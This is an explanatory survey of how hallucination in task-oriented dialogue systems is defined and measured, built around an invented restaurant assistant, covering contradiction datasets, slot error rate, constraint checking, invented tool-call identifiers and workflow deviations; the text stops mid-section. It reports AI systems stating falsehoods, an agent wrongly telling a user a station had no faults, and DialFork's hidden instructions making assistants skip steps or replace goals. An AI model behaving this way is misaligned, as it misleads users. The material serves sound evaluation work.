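# Defining and measuring hallucination in task-oriented dialogue systems

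## What a task-oriented dialogue system produces and where it can go wrong

A task-oriented dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a user to complete a specific task, such as booking a table, changing a flight or resetting a password. The user writes or speaks in ordinary language, and the system replies the same way. The conversation continues over several turns (a turn is one contribution by either side) until the task is finished or the user gives up. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace the basic design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program, in their textbook chapter *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*. They say this design dominated industrial systems for more than thirty years.

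Researchers say that a task-oriented dialogue system "hallucinates" when its response conflicts with the conversation so far or with the database it must answer from. They also use the word when the system outputs something its designers did not allow at that point in the conversation, whether or not it is true. To count either fault, an evaluator has to know what information the system received and what options it had.

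### A small example

The example from here on is an invented restaurant assistant, small enough to check by eye. Its knowledge base, the database of entities and facts it must answer from, has three rows.

| Name | Area | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | north | British | cheap |
| Saffron Yard | north | Indian | expensive |
| Bellini's | south | Italian | cheap |

Each column is a slot, a named piece of task information that takes a value. For example, "north" is a value of the area slot. A user writes that they want somewhere cheap to eat in the north. The assistant asks what kind of food they would like, and they say they don't mind. Only Kestrel fits the request, and it is the assistant's turn to reply.

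### The pipeline

Engineers have traditionally split the work between separate modules. *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains* (Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, 2024) describes four. A domain detector identifies the subject of the message, here restaurants rather than hotels or taxis, and its output determines the instructions for all the later modules. A state tracker then updates the dialogue state, which is the system's record of the slot values the user has given so far. In the example, the state is now price=cheap, area=north, food=any. TheState has to accumulate over the whole conversation because a message like "I don't mind" doesn't contain enough information for a search on its own.

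The system searches the knowledge base with that state and gets one row back. The dialogue policy then selects a dialogue act, which represents the function of a turn in structured form, such as request(food) or, in this case, inform(name=Kestrel, food=British, area=north, price=cheap). A response generator turns the act into a sentence, "Kestrel is a cheap British restaurant in the north." Spoken systems add speech recognition at the start and speech synthesis at the end, as in the standard architecture that *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025) describes.

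Any module can fail. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with invented but plausible errors for a user looking for a restaurant called Prezzo, which their database places in the west of the city. The domain detector might output "hotel". The state tracker might record the name as "Pizza Restaurant", so that the search retrieves the wrong entries. The policy might produce an act that puts Prezzo in the east. The response generator might receive a correct act but still write that it cannot find Prezzo.

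All of these errors serve the user badly, but how they are counted depends on what the response is compared with. Suppose the policy wrongly outputs area=east and the response generator writes "Prezzo is in the east." That sentence is faithful to the dialogue act but false according to the database. Counting errors in each module and counting them in final responses can therefore give different results for the same conversation, and both can be correct.

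### One model for everything

Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) pointed out two drawbacks of pipelines in *Hybrid Code Networks*. It is often unclear what the dialogue state should contain, even though the choice of action depends entirely on it, and each module needs its own specially labelled training data. A large language model can replace the whole pipeline, which makes these systems much simpler to develop, as Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026) note in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*.

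Sometimes the steps survive inside the single model. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) gives the mathematics of one such design. Write H for the conversation so far, S for the dialogue state, D for the data that the search returns, A for the action and R for the response. Then

p(S, D, A, R | H) = p(S | H) × p(A | H, S, D) × p(R | H, S, D, A)

The model predicts the state from the conversation, then the action from the conversation, state and data, then the response from all of these. The search has no factor in the formula, presumably because a given query to a given database always returns the same rows. Merging the modules does not stop errors from spreading, because the state S appears in both later factors. A wrong state therefore feeds into the action and the response, as it did in the pipeline.

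Other designs omit the intermediate steps. In its experiments, *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses one prompt for the whole job and appends descriptions of the available software functions so that the model can call them. Some designs fall between these two approaches, such as DARD, a framework mentioned in *clem:todd* (2025), in which a central language model coordinates several others, each specialised in one domain.

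An evaluator of a single-prompt system may have only the conversation, the function calls and the final text, with no written dialogue act to compare against. The text is also unconstrained, so it can offer a restaurant that does not exist. Labruna and colleagues use that case to show how a single hallucination can make the entire task fail.

### Listing what the system may do

*Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reports that responses in customer service are often still predefined, although generated ones have become more common. Designers can organise predefined responses with a finite state machine (FSM), a fixed set of conversation states with rules for which state may follow which.

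*DuIVRS-2* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a finite-state machine for an automated telephone agent that calls businesses to check their details for Baidu Maps. In its example, each state corresponds to a piece of information the agent must collect, such as the merchant's name, whether the business is open, or its brand affiliation. The owner's answer triggers the move to the next state, and if the business has closed, the conversation can go straight to the end. The candidate set consists of the responses the rules allow at a given turn. A language model receives this set and the conversation in its prompt, writes out some reasoning, and then selects one of the responses.

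Suppose the restaurant assistant works the same way. Once the user has answered the question about food, its rules permit three responses:

1. "Kestrel is a cheap British restaurant in the north."
2. "No restaurant matches your request. Would you like to try another area?"
3. "You want a cheap restaurant in the north. Is that right?"

Ordinary software fills in the names and values. The rules depend only on the stage of the conversation, so "No restaurant matches" stays on the list even when the search has found a restaurant. Naming Kestrel is the best choice here, but asking for confirmation is also acceptable. Jurafsky and Martin say that explicit confirmation makes misunderstandings easy to correct but is slow and awkward.

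Now consider three outputs that the model might produce in place of a good one.

| Output | Compared with the context | Compared with the candidate set |
|---|---|---|
| "Saffron Yard is a cheap Indian restaurant in the north." | Contradicts the knowledge base, where Saffron Yard is expensive | Not permitted |
| "How many people will be eating?" | No contradiction | Not permitted until the user has accepted a restaurant |
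| "No restaurant matches your request. Would you like to try another area?" | Contradicts the knowledge base, where Kestrel matches | Permitted |

Context here means the conversation so far plus the knowledge base results supplied to the system. The Saffron Yard sentence fails on both counts. The only problem with the question about numbers is that it comes too early. The false "no match" is hard to measure because an evaluator who checks only whether the output was on the list will pass it, and the user will believe that there is nowhere cheap to eat in the north.

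Better rules could have prevented that mistake. Williams and colleagues' system uses an "action mask", a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each possible action. The software multiplies the model's probability for each action by the matching entry, then rescales the results to sum to one, so every forbidden action has a probability of zero. Their restaurant rules allowed an offer only after database results had arrived, and ruled out questions whose answers the system already had. A similar rule could forbid "No restaurant matches" whenever the search returns a result. But a mask can't prevent the model from choosing a bad response among those it still allows.

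### What "hallucination" means in the wider literature

Dialogue research took the term "hallucination" from the broader study of text generation, which includes summarisation and translation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

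Ji and colleagues give a task-oriented example based on the dialogue act inform(name=pickwick hotel, pricerange=moderate). A response that says the hotel is expensive is an intrinsic hallucination. A response that correctly says it is moderately priced but adds that it is in San Diego is an extrinsic hallucination, because the act contains no location. The hotel may well be in San Diego. Ji and colleagues note that extrinsic content is sometimes true and even useful, though most researchers treat it with caution because nobody can verify it from the source.

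In the restaurant example, the Saffron Yard sentence and the false "no match" are both intrinsic hallucinations. If the assistant added "Kestrel has a garden," that would be extrinsic. The knowledge base has no column for gardens and the user has not mentioned one, so the context neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

Which of the two types an error belongs to can depend on whether the knowledge base is complete. Ji and colleagues also discuss a system for hotels in Hong Kong that recommends the Raffles Hotel, which is not in its knowledge base (the real one is in Singapore), and they class this as extrinsic. Labruna and colleagues require at least one matching row in the knowledge base whenever a system states that something is available, so under their rule the recommendation would be an inconsistency. A missing row is evidence against the recommendation only if the knowledge base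 is supposed to list every hotel the system can offer.

Published evaluations vary considerably on these points. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a survey presented at the International Natural Language Generation Conference (INLG), examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Their definitions differed in what annotators check the text against, whether unverifiable content counts or only direct contradiction does, and how finely errors are divided into types.

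Most of the evaluations compared the text with the system's input. Seven papers used external knowledge, and for 11 the surveyors could not tell what the annotators had checked against. Hallucination was a single category in 24 papers, 20 used several classes of error, 12 made a two-way distinction and 11 were unclear. These counts add up to 67, so the breakdown is best read as approximate. The definitions were generally too vague about unverifiable content to tabulate, and five papers gave no definition. One set of instructions defined text without hallucination as "no stuff that is not factual".

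These proportions may not generalize, because the surveyors chose their papers from the 150 that ranked highest for mentions of the relevant terms, out of 731 candidates, and only six of the evaluations concerned dialogue. But Braggaar and colleagues, who reviewed 122 studies of task-oriented dialogue systems, found much the same problem with evaluation in general. Researchers measure the same quality in different ways and do not always report clearly how.

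These choices affect how many hallucinations are counted. Annotators who check "Kestrel has a garden" against the knowledge base will record a hallucination if they count unsupported content, but not if they count only contradictions. Annotators who check against the real world would have to call the restaurant to find out whether it has a garden. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that authors state their choice on all three points, which would at least let readers see why two rates differ.

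The question "How many people will be eating?" doesn't clearly fit any of the three points. It is consistent with everything in the context and is wrong only because the rules did not allow it yet. A task-oriented system can also be tested against these rules because its designers know what the job involves and can write down in advance what the system may do at each stage. Nobody could write such a list for open-ended chat, where, as Ji and colleagues observe, people also want an engaging partner and tolerate more invention.

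Zhang and colleagues define a hallucination as any generated query that contradicts the dialogue context or falls outside the FSM's candidate set. The second condition adds more when the candidate set is more restrictive. Williams and colleagues applied their method to two customer-support domains, forgotten passwords and blocked accounts, and found only 7 and 16 distinct system actions in the data, so a complete list was easy to make. They wrote no mask for either domain because any question could reasonably follow any other.

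## Judging whether a response contradicts its context

The first condition in Zhang and colleagues' definition is that a query contradicts the dialogue context. To apply it, an evaluator must decide which parts of the context to check, since a response can agree with the user's latest message and the knowledge base but contradict an earlier turn. The evaluator must also decide how to treat content that the context neither confirms nor contradicts, which Ji and colleagues call "extrinsic" hallucination.

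### What a response can contradict

In the restaurant example, the user has asked for somewhere cheap in the north and has just said they don't mind what food it serves. Here are four possible replies.

| Reply | Latest message | Earlier turns | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saffron Yard is a cheap Indian restaurant in the north." | No conflict | No conflict | Contradiction: Saffron Yard is expensive |
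| "Bellini's is a cheap Italian restaurant in the south." | No conflict | Contradiction: the user asked for the north | No conflict |
| "Kestrel is cheap and in the north, but it doesn't serve the Indian food you asked for." | Contradiction: the user has no preference | No conflict | No conflict |
| "Kestrel is a cheap British restaurant in the north with a garden." | No conflict | No conflict | Unsupported: no column for gardens |

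The reply about Bellini's passes a check against the knowledge base alone, because everything in it is true, but it doesn't help a user who wants to eat in the north.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, built a dataset around this three-way division. They took dialogues from an existing collection, cut them off after a system turn and dropped empty replies such as "Thanks". Software created contradictions with the knowledge base by swapping an entity in the last response for another from the same database. Students rewrote responses by hand to contradict the user's query or the earlier turns, because this takes more understanding. Three people then checked the labels on every example.

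The result was 3,190 dialogues, split into 2,553 for training, 319 for validation and 318 for testing. Two new annotators relabelled 1,000 of them, and their agreement with the existing labels had a kappa of 0.812, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

About 65% of the responses contain a contradiction. Of all responses, 52% contradict the knowledge base, 49% the current query and 21% the earlier turns. These rates add up to 122% because a response can have more than one label, and contradictory responses have nearly two on average. In one example, the user asks for directions to a place called Valero, avoiding traffic, and the system offers a route to Willows Market "even though with heavy traffic". That reply ignores the request, abandons the place discussed earlier and reports heavy traffic when the knowledge base lists it as clear, so adding the three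 rates would count it three times.

In 2021 the best model, BART, got all three labels right for 51.3% of the test responses, compared with 93.2% for human experts. It did worst on contradictions of earlier turns, with an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.74 for the query and 0.76 for the knowledge base. (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when a model misses contradictions or raises false alarms.) Qin and colleagues attribute this to references that only the earlier conversation can resolve. For example, a user who writes "can i have the address" doesn't name the restaurant, so the model has to infer which one they mean.

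Later systems have surpassed those scores. *Improving Consistency Identification in Task-oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a trained model that gets all three labels right 59.2% of the time. It also tests three cooperating copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one for each kind of contradiction, which reached 58.4% with no training on the dataset. The GPT-4o system beat the trained model on each label separately. Contradictions with earlier turns were still the hardest to identify, with a score of 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the query and 0.83 for the knowledge base.

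GPT-4o is also an old model. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations in which an AI agent uses software tools. Some of the conversations contained deliberately inserted errors, such as a misreading of a tool's results. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 50%. The errors are broader than those in CI-ToD and the scores are not comparable, but anyone who plans to use a language model as a judge should first check its judgments against human labels.

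### Whether unsupported content counts

A much stricter test is to require that a response follow from the knowledge supplied. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, use this definition for conversations in which a person asks about a topic and a bot answers from Wikipedia. Write K for the set of facts supplied and u for the response. Then u is faithful if

there is a non-empty subset Γ of K such that Γ ⊨ u

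The symbol ⊨ means that u must be true whenever everything in Γ is true. Under this rule, the garden reply fails even if Kestrel really has a garden. When the supplied facts don't contain the answer, the bot has to say so and then offer what it does have, for example "I don't know about a garden, but Kestrel serves British food."

Dziri and colleagues found that only 20.9% of the human-written bot responses in an older dataset were faithful. One writer, given a sentence defining surfing, replied that they absolutely loved to surf. A test that checks only for contradiction would pass this unfaithful reply, because the definition doesn't contradict it. After paid workers edited the dataset's responses, 94.4% of a checked sample was faithful.

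The definition needs some adjustment for task-oriented systems. "You want a cheap restaurant in the north" follows from the conversation rather than the knowledge base, so an evaluator has to add the user's messages to K. "Kestrel is the only cheap restaurant in the north" is harder to judge because it follows only if the knowledge base is complete.

*Are you a Good Assistant?* (Labruna, Brenna and colleagues, 2024) shows how much it matters whether a measure counts contradictions or unsupported additions, because it scores both on the same turns. Two copies of Llama-3 8B, a small open model, talked to each other as customer and restaurant-booking assistant. GPT-4o then judged whether each of 656 assistant turns that referred to the database contradicted it, and whether each introduced information that wasn't there.

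| What counts as a hallucination | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Contradictions only | 59% |
| Unsupported content only | 62% |
| Either | 74% |

All three figures describe the same 656 turns, which GPT-4o judged one exchange at a time. When it judged whole dialogues at once, its agreement with human annotators was close to chance (kappa of 0.15 for contradictions and 0.06 for unsupported content). Judging turn by turn raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.49, but GPT-4o could not catch replies this way that contradicted something said in an earlier exchange.

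Checking only for contradictions can miss most flawed answers. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) studied the answers that four small open language models wrote after a software tool returned its results, which is close to what a booking assistant does after a search. They had other language models label the faults. Among 2,155 flawed answers, 14.2% contradicted the tool's output, 29.8% added unsupported content, 23.3% mentioned an action or capability that no available tool could supply, and 32.7% left out something the user had asked for. These shares are rough because each answer received a single label even if it had several faults.

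Annotators also need a written rule for what counts as "unsupported". Some reviewers of a sample of the ToolHACE dataset counted a harmless offer of further help as added content, and others didn't. It is probably safest to label contradictions and unsupported content separately and publish both sets of labels, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Slot error rate

Researchers who work on response generators have often avoided these judgements by counting slots. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, define the slot error rate as

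slot error rate = (p + q) / N

where N is the number of slots in the dialogue act, p is the number missing from the response and q is the number of redundant ones. Their generator wrote placeholders for the values, which software filled in afterwards, so a program could count the slots by exact matching.

Suppose the restaurant assistant's policy selects inform(name=Kestrel, area=north, price=cheap), leaving out the food. The generator writes "Kestrel is a British restaurant in the north." The act has three slots. Price is missing and food is redundant, so the rate is (1 + 1) / 3, or 67%. For several responses, the evaluator divides the total number of errors by the total number of slots. If the next response renders all four slots of its act correctly, the rate over both is 2/7, or 29%.

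Nothing in the Kestrel sentence is false, though. Suppose instead that the policy selects inform(name=Saffron Yard, price=cheap) when the restaurant is not cheap, and the generator writes "Saffron Yard is cheap." The response is false, but its slot error rate is zero because the measure compares a response only with the dialogue act, not with the knowledge base or the earlier turns.

It has other blind spots. Kestrel's garden is invisible because there is no slot for gardens. Wen and colleagues note that exact matching can't handle yes-or-no slots or a "don't care" value, as when a user will eat anything. Matching placeholders also confirms only that a price appears, not that it is the right price. The organisers of a 2017 text generation competition used a wider formula, which they give in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019):

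slot error rate = (missed + added + value errors + repetitions) / slots

Missing information was the most common problem in that competition, and systems that added less tended to leave out more. Two systems could therefore have the same slot error rate even if one invents facts and the other omits them. Only the first is hallucinating, so separate counts of invented and omitted facts are more useful than the combined rate. These measures don't work for a single-prompt system without dialogue acts.

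### Treating a dialogue as a set of constraints

Labruna and colleagues' method needs only the finished dialogue and the knowledge base. It treats consistency as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, possible values for each, and rules about which combinations are allowed. In Sudoku, for example, the empty cells are the variables, the digits are the values, and the rules forbid repeating a digit in a row, column or box.

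The variables in a dialogue are all the pieces of text that mention a slot value or a number of matching entries, and the rules come from six patterns.

| Pattern | What it requires | Example from the restaurant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value belongs to the right slot | "A restaurant in the ..." takes an area, not a food |
| C2 | Mentions of the same value match across the dialogue | If the user asks for the north, the reply is about the north |
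| C3 | Values of one slot within an utterance differ | "British, Indian or Italian", not "British, British or Italian" |
| C4 | If the text says nothing matches, no row matches | "There are no French restaurants" |
| C5 | If the text says something matches, at least one row does | "We have cheap restaurants in the south" |
| C6 | A stated number equals the number of matching rows | "There are two restaurants in the north" |

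A program called a solver then finds the combinations of values that satisfy all the rules. If the values in the dialogue match one of these solutions, the dialogue is consistent. If they don't, the program picks the most similar solution, and the differences show what to change.

Suppose the assistant replies, "There are two cheap restaurants in the north." Together with the user's request, this gives five variables: x₁ = cheap and x₂ = north from the user, then x₃ = two, x₄ = cheap and x₅ = north from the assistant. The two relevant rules are

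C2: x₄ = x₁ and x₅ = x₂

C6: the number of rows with price x₄ and area x₅ = x₃

The reply satisfies C2, since it repeats the user's price and area. It breaks C6, because only Kestrel is both cheap and in the north. The nearest solution changes only "two" to "one", so four of the five variables are right, but the dialogue as a whole is inconsistent.

The reply "There is one cheap restaurant in the south" satisfies C6 because of Bellini's, but it violates C2 because the user asked for the north. The nearest solution is not unique, because the method treats both speakers' words as variables. Changing "south" to "north" in the reply repairs the dialogue, and so does changing "north" to "south" in the user's request. Someone measuring the assistant's errors would want to hold the user's words fixed.

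C2 also depends on knowing which mentions belong together. If the user later writes "What about the south?", they have changed their request, and a reply about the south is correct. A rule that tied every mention of an area to the first one would report a contradiction.

### How well the method finds contradictions

Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 pairs of a dialogue and a knowledge base. Half the pairs were consistent and half were not, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The dialogues came from MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of more than ten thousand conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and similar services.

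| How the method obtained the variables | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human annotations, whole dialogue | 91.6% |
| Human annotations, one turn at a time | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole dialogue | 75.9% |

The drop from 91.6% to 79.0% shows how much the result depends on seeing the whole conversation. For someone without hand-annotated dialogues, the relevant figure is 75.9%. Labruna and colleagues attribute most of the additional errors to GPT-4o's mistakes in extracting the variables, not to the rules. The last two rows differ by about three dialogues, too few to rank them.

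The test favoured the method because the researchers created the inconsistent dialogues by randomly changing slot values to break the rules about the knowledge base. The patterns cover exactly this kind of error, but real systems also make others, like the garden. The choice of consistent dialogues also favoured the method. Annotation errors had made about 10% of the source dialogues inconsistent, and the researchers removed these after inspecting them manually and checking them with the same constraint method.

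That 10% matters to anyone who uses MultiWOZ as a standard of correctness, because a system could match the reference dialogue and still contradict the database. The accuracy figures also don't separate missed contradictions from false alarms. If a system is usually right, even a modest false alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there are real contradictions.

### What the 14% figure measures

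In a second experiment, Labruna and colleagues blanked out the slot values in 950 MultiWOZ dialogues and asked language models to fill them in from a knowledge base. The solver then checked the results.

| Model or baseline | Fully consistent dialogues | Variables right |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent value for the slot | 6% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 41% |
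| o1 | 14% | 42% |

The two columns differ so much partly because a dialogue has about ten variables on average and one wrong value is enough to fail it.

The 86% figure comes from models dating from 2024 or earlier on an unusual task, so it doesn't show how often language models contradict themselves in conversations generally. The blanks included the user's turns, so a model had to invent a request and then make the rest of a fixed script agree with it, whereas a booking assistant receives the request and can choose its own words.

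Some blanks were nearly impossible to fill correctly. The prompt restricted the models to information from the knowledge base, but a sentence such as "There are no ... restaurants" needs a value that doesn't match anything in it. In one published example, both restaurants in the knowledge base are Italian. The model wrote, falsely, that there were no Italian restaurants, but the knowledge base contained no other food it could have used.

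Removing the rule about exact numbers, C6, raised the share of consistent dialogues to 21%, and removing all three rules about the knowledge base raised it to 23%. Labruna and colleagues conclude that agreement with the knowledge base is the main difficulty. That may well be right, but some of the numbers may have carried over from an earlier version of the work. That version, *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024), has identical figures for both removals, although it tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo on 131 dialogues.

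More seriously, some dialogues have no valid solution. In the restaurant example, C3 requires three different prices for "Would you like somewhere cheap, moderate or expensive?", but the knowledge base has only two. Taken literally, the rules can also conflict. In "Kestrel is cheap and Bellini's is cheap too", C2 requires the two prices to match and C3 requires them to differ.

Labruna and colleagues give two rules for dialogues that have no solution. Under the first, a model should leave the blanks empty or fill them with values from outside the knowledge base. Under the second, the dialogue is inconsistent. A model that follows its prompt and fills every blank from the knowledge base fails under both rules.

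In the 2024 version, 56 of the 131 dialogues had no solution, and all of them scored zero. Overall, 15% of the dialogues, or about 20, were fully consistent, but those 20 make up about 27% of the 75 dialogues that a model could have got right.

The newer paper groups dialogues by their number of solutions, starting at one, but the groups add up to only 744 of the 950 dialogues. If the other 206 had no solution and scored zero, the same correction applies.

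| Experiment | Measure | As reported | Solvable dialogues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 131 dialogues | Fully consistent | 15% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 131 dialogues | Variables right | 27% | 56% |
| o1, 950 dialogues | Fully consistent | 14% | about 18% |
| o1, 950 dialogues | Variables right | 42% | about 61% |

The last two rows are estimates, because the solver may have failed on some of the 206 for another reason, such as running out of time. If the estimates are close, o1 got most of the variables right when a right answer existed, and the reported 42% understates its accuracy by nearly 20 points.

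## Judging whether an output was permitted

A restaurant assistant might ask "How many people will be eating?" before the user has accepted a restaurant. The question makes no statement, so nothing in the knowledge base or the conversation can contradict it. Its only fault is that the rules don't allow it yet. An output that breaks the rules in this way is a structural deviation. Zhang and colleagues' second condition, that a query falls outside the candidate set, covers one type of structural deviation. Other types break other rules and need different checks.

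### Levels of rules

Suppose the restaurant assistant can call two functions. The search function takes an area, a type of food and a price, and the book function takes a restaurant, a time and a number of people. The assistant also has a workflow, which sets out the steps a conversation should follow and their permitted order: collect the user's preferences, search, offer a restaurant, collect the booking details, and book.

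| Level | Example of a failure | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Format | search(area=north, price=cheap with no closing bracket | A parser |
| Schema | search(district=north), when the slot's name is "area" | The list of functions, slots and values |
| Candidate set | "How many people will be eating?" before the user has accepted a restaurant | The responses permitted at this turn |
| Order of steps | "You want a cheap restaurant in the north. Is that right?" after the user has already said yes twice | The workflow and the whole conversation |
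| Goal | The assistant keeps asking for feedback on its service and never offers a restaurant | A statement of what the conversation is for |

Software can check the first two levels without reading the conversation, and the third if the designers have written a candidate set for every turn. The third and fourth levels overlap. If a finite state machine has a separate state for every point in the conversation, any step out of order is also outside the candidate set. But the restaurant assistant's candidate set includes the confirmation question no matter how often the user says yes, so a check of each turn on its own would pass every repetition. Checking the goal level usually requires someone to read the conversation and decide what the assistant was trying to do.

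The rules can also be wrong. If a user asks whether Kestrel has parking, the best answer is probably "I don't have information about parking." That answer isn't on the assistant's list, so an evaluator would have to record a deviation. A high rate of structural deviation may therefore mean the list is too short.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to judge the model's raw output or the output after software has repaired it. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, found that all five models they tested sometimes wrote the dialogue state in an invalid structure. They note that a more robust parser could fix most of these errors. Evaluators who judge raw output will count faults that no user would notice. If they judge repaired output instead, the results depend on the parser as well as the model.

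### Valid calls with invented identifiers

A call can pass the format and schema checks and still refer to something that doesn't exist. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an AI agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. A user asked about faults at the bonding station, and the agent queried the database for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The query ran without an error and returned no rows, so the agent reported that the station had no faults, although it had the highest fault rate on the line that week.

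The restaurant assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it has a menu function that accepts any text as the restaurant's identifier. Kestrel's identifier is R1, but the model writes menu(KESTREL-1), gets an empty result and tells the user that Kestrel has no menu. An evaluator who compares this reply with the results the system received will find no contradiction, because the result was empty. To find the error, they have to check the identifier in the call or compare the reply with the whole knowledge base.

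Chethan tested this with 72 questions about six simulated industries, using Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. When the functions accepted free text, 31 of the 72 calls (43%) contained an invented identifier. When the functions listed the permitted values, none did. The 43% is not a general rate for language models, because Chethan tested only one model and the free-text version gave it no list of identifiers. The listed values also came with background information about each station, but Chethan accepts that a plain list would probably have removed most of the errors.

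What happened after the bad calls is less clear. According to the paper's text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers led to empty results and four caused database errors. But the results table counts 27 empty results separately, as coming from valid queries. If the text is right, 27 other calls are unaccounted for. In both versions, only 14 of 72 results are correct.

Once the schema lists the permitted values, software can reject "BOND-1" as a schema violation before the query runs. The strictness of the schema also affects measurement, because a loose schema produces fewer violations than a strict one for the same behaviour.

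Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, give a definition that doesn't depend on the schema. They studied coding agents, which edit and run software. Write φ(a) for everything that must be true for an action a to work, and s for the state of the environment just before it. Then the set of false assumptions is

H(a, s) = { p in φ(a) : p is false in s }

and the call is hallucinated if this set is not empty. The call menu(KESTREL-1) assumes that a menu function exists, which is true, and that a restaurant has the identifier KESTREL-1, which is false.

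Shan and colleagues confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 tool calls, or 7.9%, were hallucinated. Only 12.7% of these broke the tool-call schema, so a schema check alone would have missed about seven in eight. Most of the others relied on files, Python modules or names that weren't there. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found candidates through error messages, and some hallucinated calls, like the one for "BOND-1", don't produce any.

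### DialFork's model of a workflow

Checking calls one at a time won't reveal an assistant that does valid things in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this "procedural hallucination" and built a collection of dialogues for testing methods that detect it. They describe a workflow as

W = (S, A, δ, O)

where S is the set of conversation states, A is the set of actions the agent can take, δ is the transition function and O is the objective. The transition function takes the current state and the user's input and returns the next state. In the restaurant assistant, one state is "waiting for an answer to the offer". If the user accepts, δ gives "collecting booking details", and if the user refuses, it gives "searching". The objective is a booked table.

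DialFork's four types of procedural hallucination each change a different part of W. In one of its dialogues, a user wants to arrange a viewing of a particular apartment and has just given his name. The correct next step is to ask which apartment.

| Type | What changes | What the assistant does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow identity corruption | The states, actions and transitions come from a different workflow | Asks about bedrooms, price and floor, as if he were searching for an apartment |
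| Step selection policy corruption | The transition function | Asks for a message to the letting agency, which belongs at the end |
| Goal replacement | The objective | Suggests co-living spaces |
| Conflicting system constraints | A second objective competes with the first | Asks him to confirm that his name is Mark |

The last type is the hardest to call a fault, because asking a user to confirm a detail is often good practice and the assistant still completes every step of the workflow. It becomes a problem when the assistant asks the user to confirm everything, as it does later in this dialogue.

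Burdisso and colleagues stress that no sentence in such a conversation needs to be false, and none of the four replies to Mark is. But skipping steps can also produce false statements. In a simplified example from the same paper, the assistant says the viewing is booked before the user has chosen an apartment. An evaluator who counts false statements and skipped steps separately should include that reply in both counts.

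### Altering a dialogue from a chosen turn

To build the collection, Burdisso and colleagues started from STAR, a dataset in which one person played the user and another played the system by following a flowchart. They gave the same instructions to two copies of a language model, Gemma4-31B, and kept 2,134 of the resulting dialogues as sound examples.

They then ran each dialogue again with the same random seed. A seed fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes, so the second run repeats the first apart from occasional small changes in wording. Just before a chosen turn, the software inserted a hidden instruction telling the system's side to misbehave in one of the four ways. The dialogue is therefore sound up to that turn and faulty from there on. If the sound version has T system turns, the four starting points are

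t(k) = 1 + round((k − 1) × T / 4), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

In a dialogue with eight system turns, the problem starts at turn 1, 3, 5 or 7. Four problem types and four starting points give 16 altered versions of each sound dialogue, for 34,144 altered dialogues and 36,278 in total. They cover 24 tasks, such as booking hotels and reporting bank fraud. The hidden instructions also vary; for example, there are five ways to corrupt the order of steps, including skipping, repeating and looping.

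The main benefit is that the researchers know where each deviation begins without asking anyone, although they also had 30 people check a sample. The collection cannot be used to estimate how often real systems deviate, because 94% of its dialogues were designed to deviate.

The simulated dialogues are also tidier than real ones. The simulated users were told not to give concrete details in their first message, which makes it easy for the assistant to ask for each detail in the proper order. A real user might write "Table for two at Kestrel at eight, please" and make several of those steps unnecessary. The instructions for the altered dialogues also require the assistant to misbehave until the end, whereas a real system might skip one step and then recover.

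### Finding the turn where a dialogue goes wrong

One of DialFork's tests is to name the first turn that goes off track, or to report that none does. Burdisso and colleagues tried two simple "streaming" detectors, which read a conversation as it happens and never see the workflow. The detectors learn from 1,061 sound dialogues. An embedding model turns each utterance into a list of numbers, so that similar utterances get similar numbers, and the software groups them into types such as "asks for the user's name". It then counts how often each type follows the two before it, which gives a probability for every new turn:

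p(t) = P(type of turn t | types of turns t − 2 and t − 1)

Suppose that after a user has asked for a viewing and given a name, the assistant nearly always asks which apartment they want. A question about a message to the letting agency would then have a very low probability. One detector flags the first turn whose probability falls below a threshold. The other flags a sudden rise in −log p(t), which measures how surprising the turn is.

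The researchers compared these detectors with five open language models that read the complete dialogue, with or without the workflow. The test set had 1,073 sound dialogues and 17,168 altered ones.

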